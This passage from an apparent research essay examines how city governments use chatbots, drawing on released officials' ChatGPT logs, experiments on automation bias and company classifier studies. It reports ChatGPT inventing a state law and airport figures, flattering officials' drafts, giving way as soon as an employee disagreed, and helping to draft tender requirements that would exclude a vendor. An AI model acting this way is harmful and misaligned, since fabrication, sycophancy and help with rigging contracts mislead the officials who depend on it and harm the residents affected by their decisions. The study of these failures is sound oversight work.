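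Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice, organise and resist. The evidence so far includes small examples of this. Kingsland rescinded its data centre ordinance, and Snohomish County began to set up a residents' assembly on AI after reporters published other governments' chats. A study that recorded only growing use would miss this kind of resistance, so researchers should also count the tasks that officials take back from AI. The examples don't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that resistance will become harder as AI takes over more of the economy.

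### Does human review catch the mistakes?

The mayors of Everett and Bellingham say their staff review everything AI writes. Researchers have long questioned whether such review works. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research from 1983 which found that automation leaves people to monitor machines, the job they do worst. It also cites a 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms amount to rubber stamps in practice.

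Recent experiments give reasons to worry about relying on AI. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles across three experiments. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. When people consulted it and it was right, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 15 points lower, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

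Participants accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people choose the puzzles' tempting wrong answers without any help. Based on the 25-point and 15-point figures, a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than 37.5% of the time. People can therefore rely on AI too much and still do better on average than they would without it, though that average gain doesn't help someone who loses a permit because of one of the mistakes.

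Unlike people solving puzzles, city staff often know the subject and may have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the software and whether people are accountable. Shaw and Nave found that participants overrode wrong answers far more often when they had immediate feedback and a reward for accuracy. Officials seldom get such feedback, even if they are accountable. In Kingsland, for example, the water superintendent's doubts about the backflow fee became public only after the city had adopted it.

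*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment on information searches in which participants who trusted the chatbot more or reported greater familiarity did worse when its first answer was wrong. In the experiment closest to government work, a randomised trial described in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a chatbot helped public benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate.

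Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that public employees are using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. Released records could show how often this happens. Researchers could check whether each legal citation in a city's chats is correct, then see whether it appears in the finished documents. If 40% of the correct citations but only 10% of the wrong ones appeared there, staff would be removing most of the errors. If both rates were 40%, staff would not be filtering out errors when they reviewed the output.

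The comparison should use right and wrong citations from the same draft, because officials may abandon a bad draft for other reasons. It needs the right ones because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, a good reviewer both catches errors and leaves correct work alone, and someone who deleted every citation would catch all the errors. The same paper cites an experiment in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. A log in which an official asks ChatGPT for its reasons is therefore weak evidence of careful review.

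A city could run a stricter test by planting errors that reviewers ought to flag and counting how many they miss, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. A reply to the post warns that this would mostly catch the failures that testers expect. The test could miss a reviewer who spots a mistake but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or a department that responds slowly to a correct warning. Emails and minutes might show both, so researchers should request them along with the chats.

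### Invented facts and flattery

Some of the mistakes in the Washington logs were serious. When an Everett police officer asked ChatGPT for a social media policy for a civilian crime analyst, it cited a state law that doesn't exist. ChatGPT also made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport for a planner updating the city's comprehensive plan. An Everett finance official who asked about a pollution cleanup liability was referred to a nonexistent document and complained to ChatGPT about it. Sanford found that officials often caught such errors. But reporters can find caught errors more easily than unnoticed ones, because the officials' complaints appear in the logs.

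At *GovChat*'s error rate of 19% for legal citations, a memo with five citations would have a 65% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.81⁵). The true chance is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. The harm depends on the kind of error, since a wrong section number is easier to correct than an invented law.

None of these figures describes current models. Sanford published his findings in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so nearly all the chats must have involved older models. Most of Everett's staff also used the free version of ChatGPT. *GovChat*'s threads run from 2023 to 2026, a period of rapid progress, so its overall error rate of 19% could reflect a steady 19% or a fall from 35% in the first half of the citations to 3% in the second. Those two histories would call for very different policies, so future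 collections should report errors by date and, where possible, by model.

Flattery could be harder to fix than invented laws. ChatGPT told Washington officials that their reports and policies were "excellent" and "impressively broad and forward-looking". When an employee asked how a zoning proposal would affect a poor neighbourhood in Everett, ChatGPT praised the proposal as "thoughtfully designed". GPT-5 was noticeably less flattering, but after users complained, OpenAI said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier". The amount of flattery in a city's logs may therefore depend on when the chats took place.

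Users' preferences are part of the reason chatbots flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that users of Claude.ai, a chatbot service from the AI company Anthropic, gave a thumbs-up more often than average to chats that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Companies train chatbots partly on such preferences, so they may be rewarding harmful behaviour. Officials' logs could show whether praise affects their work. If officials stop revising a draft once ChatGPT has praised it, and outside experts find those drafts no better than others, the flattery is probably making policy worse.

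### Better tests for models

Researchers could also give the officials' tasks to newer models. The Bellingham request for tender requirements that would exclude a vendor is a realistic test of whether a model will help rig a contract, as ChatGPT did in 2025. Researchers could also reuse the analysis of Everett's 29 public comments, in which ChatGPT conceded as soon as an employee disagreed. They could have several people classify the comments, then challenge a model's analysis to see whether the model defends it when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong.

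Existing large collections of chats seem to include few by officials at work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* analysed 4.3 million chats from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. In *GovChat*, policy analysis alone accounts for 20.2% of threads. The gap is probably real, because the first study used a broader definition.

Still, 3.9% of 4.3 million is about 168,000 chats, some 50 times the size of *GovChat*. Government logs are valuable because they include the employees who have to answer complaints to an agency, while the public collections include people who want help writing them. A model that helps residents write persuasive complaints might also help officials write persuasive refusals, which a test that covered only residents would miss.

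The chats also reached researchers in different ways. The largest public collection, WildChat, comes from people who agreed to release their chats in return for access to a chatbot. Another comes from a website where people compare models, and its chats date from April to August 2023. The third consists of chats that users chose to share by link. By contrast, most of the officials were trying to get their work done, and the law required their employers to release their chats.

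Government prompts have drawbacks as test material. Many make sense only with the draft ordinance or spreadsheet that the official uploaded, so researchers need the attachments too. AI companies may also train new models on the logs once they are public, and a model could then do well on the test because the answers were in its training data. Researchers who build a test should keep some of the tasks private.

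### Do officials follow the rules?

Sanford found no labels in Everett's records, but that doesn't mean staff broke the city's labelling rule every time. The rule covered only material released for policy decisions, which would include a policy report but surely not an Instagram post about the first day of spring. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would have to decide which documents the rule covered before they looked for labels. If 200 published texts came from ChatGPT, the rule covered 30 of them, and ten of those 30 had labels, the compliance rate would be 33%, not the 5% they would get by counting all 200.

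Officials also disagree about when AI use should be labelled. Everett's mayor thought people would want to know when government uses AI. Bellingham's mayor doubted that labels would be needed in the long run, because AI is becoming common. Bellingham's communications director saw no need to disclose AI use that only made technical language more readable. Researchers could use the logs to measure how much AI-written text each position would leave unlabelled.

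Some employees may not know the rules. In a survey of public workers in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), frontline staff used generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules for it. The researchers recommend teaching the rules through supervisors and training, and attaching them to the AI tools. If a city added a reminder to its chatbot, researchers could test its effect by comparing how many documents carried labels before and after.

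Retention rules are harder to check, because the release doesn't include chats that officials wrongly failed to keep. Usage counts can show that chats are missing, but not whether staff deleted them lawfully. Rules about which tools staff may use are much easier to check. After Everett moved its staff to Copilot, any work chat in ChatGPT without an exemption would be a breach.

### Where records requests can't reach

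Public records laws don't generally apply to private companies, including AI laboratories. This is a serious gap for alignment researchers, because nobody can use these laws to find out how much of its safety research a laboratory delegates to its models. A government contractor's chats with AI may also be unavailable, unless the contract gives the public body a right to them.

The gap matters for gradual disempowerment as well. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the economy, culture and the state, but records requests cover only the state. Kulveit and colleagues discuss three parts of the state: tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. Requests work best for the legal system, because cities publish their ordinances and officials can release the chats behind them. Some police departments have released chats, but exemptions for classified material protect much of what armies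 and intelligence agencies do. Kulveit and colleagues consider soldiers and police who can refuse orders an important check on governments, so researchers would have the least evidence about the part of the state where losing human control could be most dangerous.

Automated agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without a person typing each request, may leave no chats at all. Suppose staff at a licensing office ask a chatbot about 500 applications a year, until the city installs an agent that decides all of them. The number of chats would fall from 500 to zero, and a researcher who counted only chats would conclude that the office had stopped using AI, when it had actually delegated every decision to it. Researchers should therefore also ask for the agent's technical documents and activity logs.

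### Would the companies' own logs be better?

AI companies hold far more chats than any records request could produce, and they know the date and model of each one. For example, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer chats from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. That rate amounts to over 1,100 chats in the company's data, but in a collection the size of *GovChat* it would amount to only two or three threads, too few to study.

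Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe risks became more common in chats that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, but different kinds of people may have started to leave ratings. A company could settle this by following the same accounts over time, which would take years of records requests.

Company logs are clearly better for measuring how common a behaviour is and whether it is growing. But this study can't answer the questions about government. It covered consumer accounts and didn't separate officials from anyone else. Its categories concern personal values, so a chat in which a city manager lets AI set a water fee might not count as risky. The researchers analysed each chat on its own for privacy reasons, and couldn't follow a draft into a city's laws. They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted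 a distorted value judgment, but warn that people rarely come back to a chat to say so.

The other objection is that usage logs often aren't independent. Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that they often require inside access or depend on what the monitored organisation chooses to report. Sharma and colleagues did publish a result unflattering to Anthropic, since the rise coincided with the release of its new models. But outsiders can't check the classifications because the raw chats are private. The researchers report that over 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would count towards that figure even if a person had chosen "moderate".

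Released government chats could provide the missing check on an AI company's classifier. Outside researchers could classify a few thousand of the chats by hand, and the company could run its classifier on the same ones. If the results agreed, the company could apply the classifier to all its government accounts and publish the totals, including those for cities that had refused every records request.
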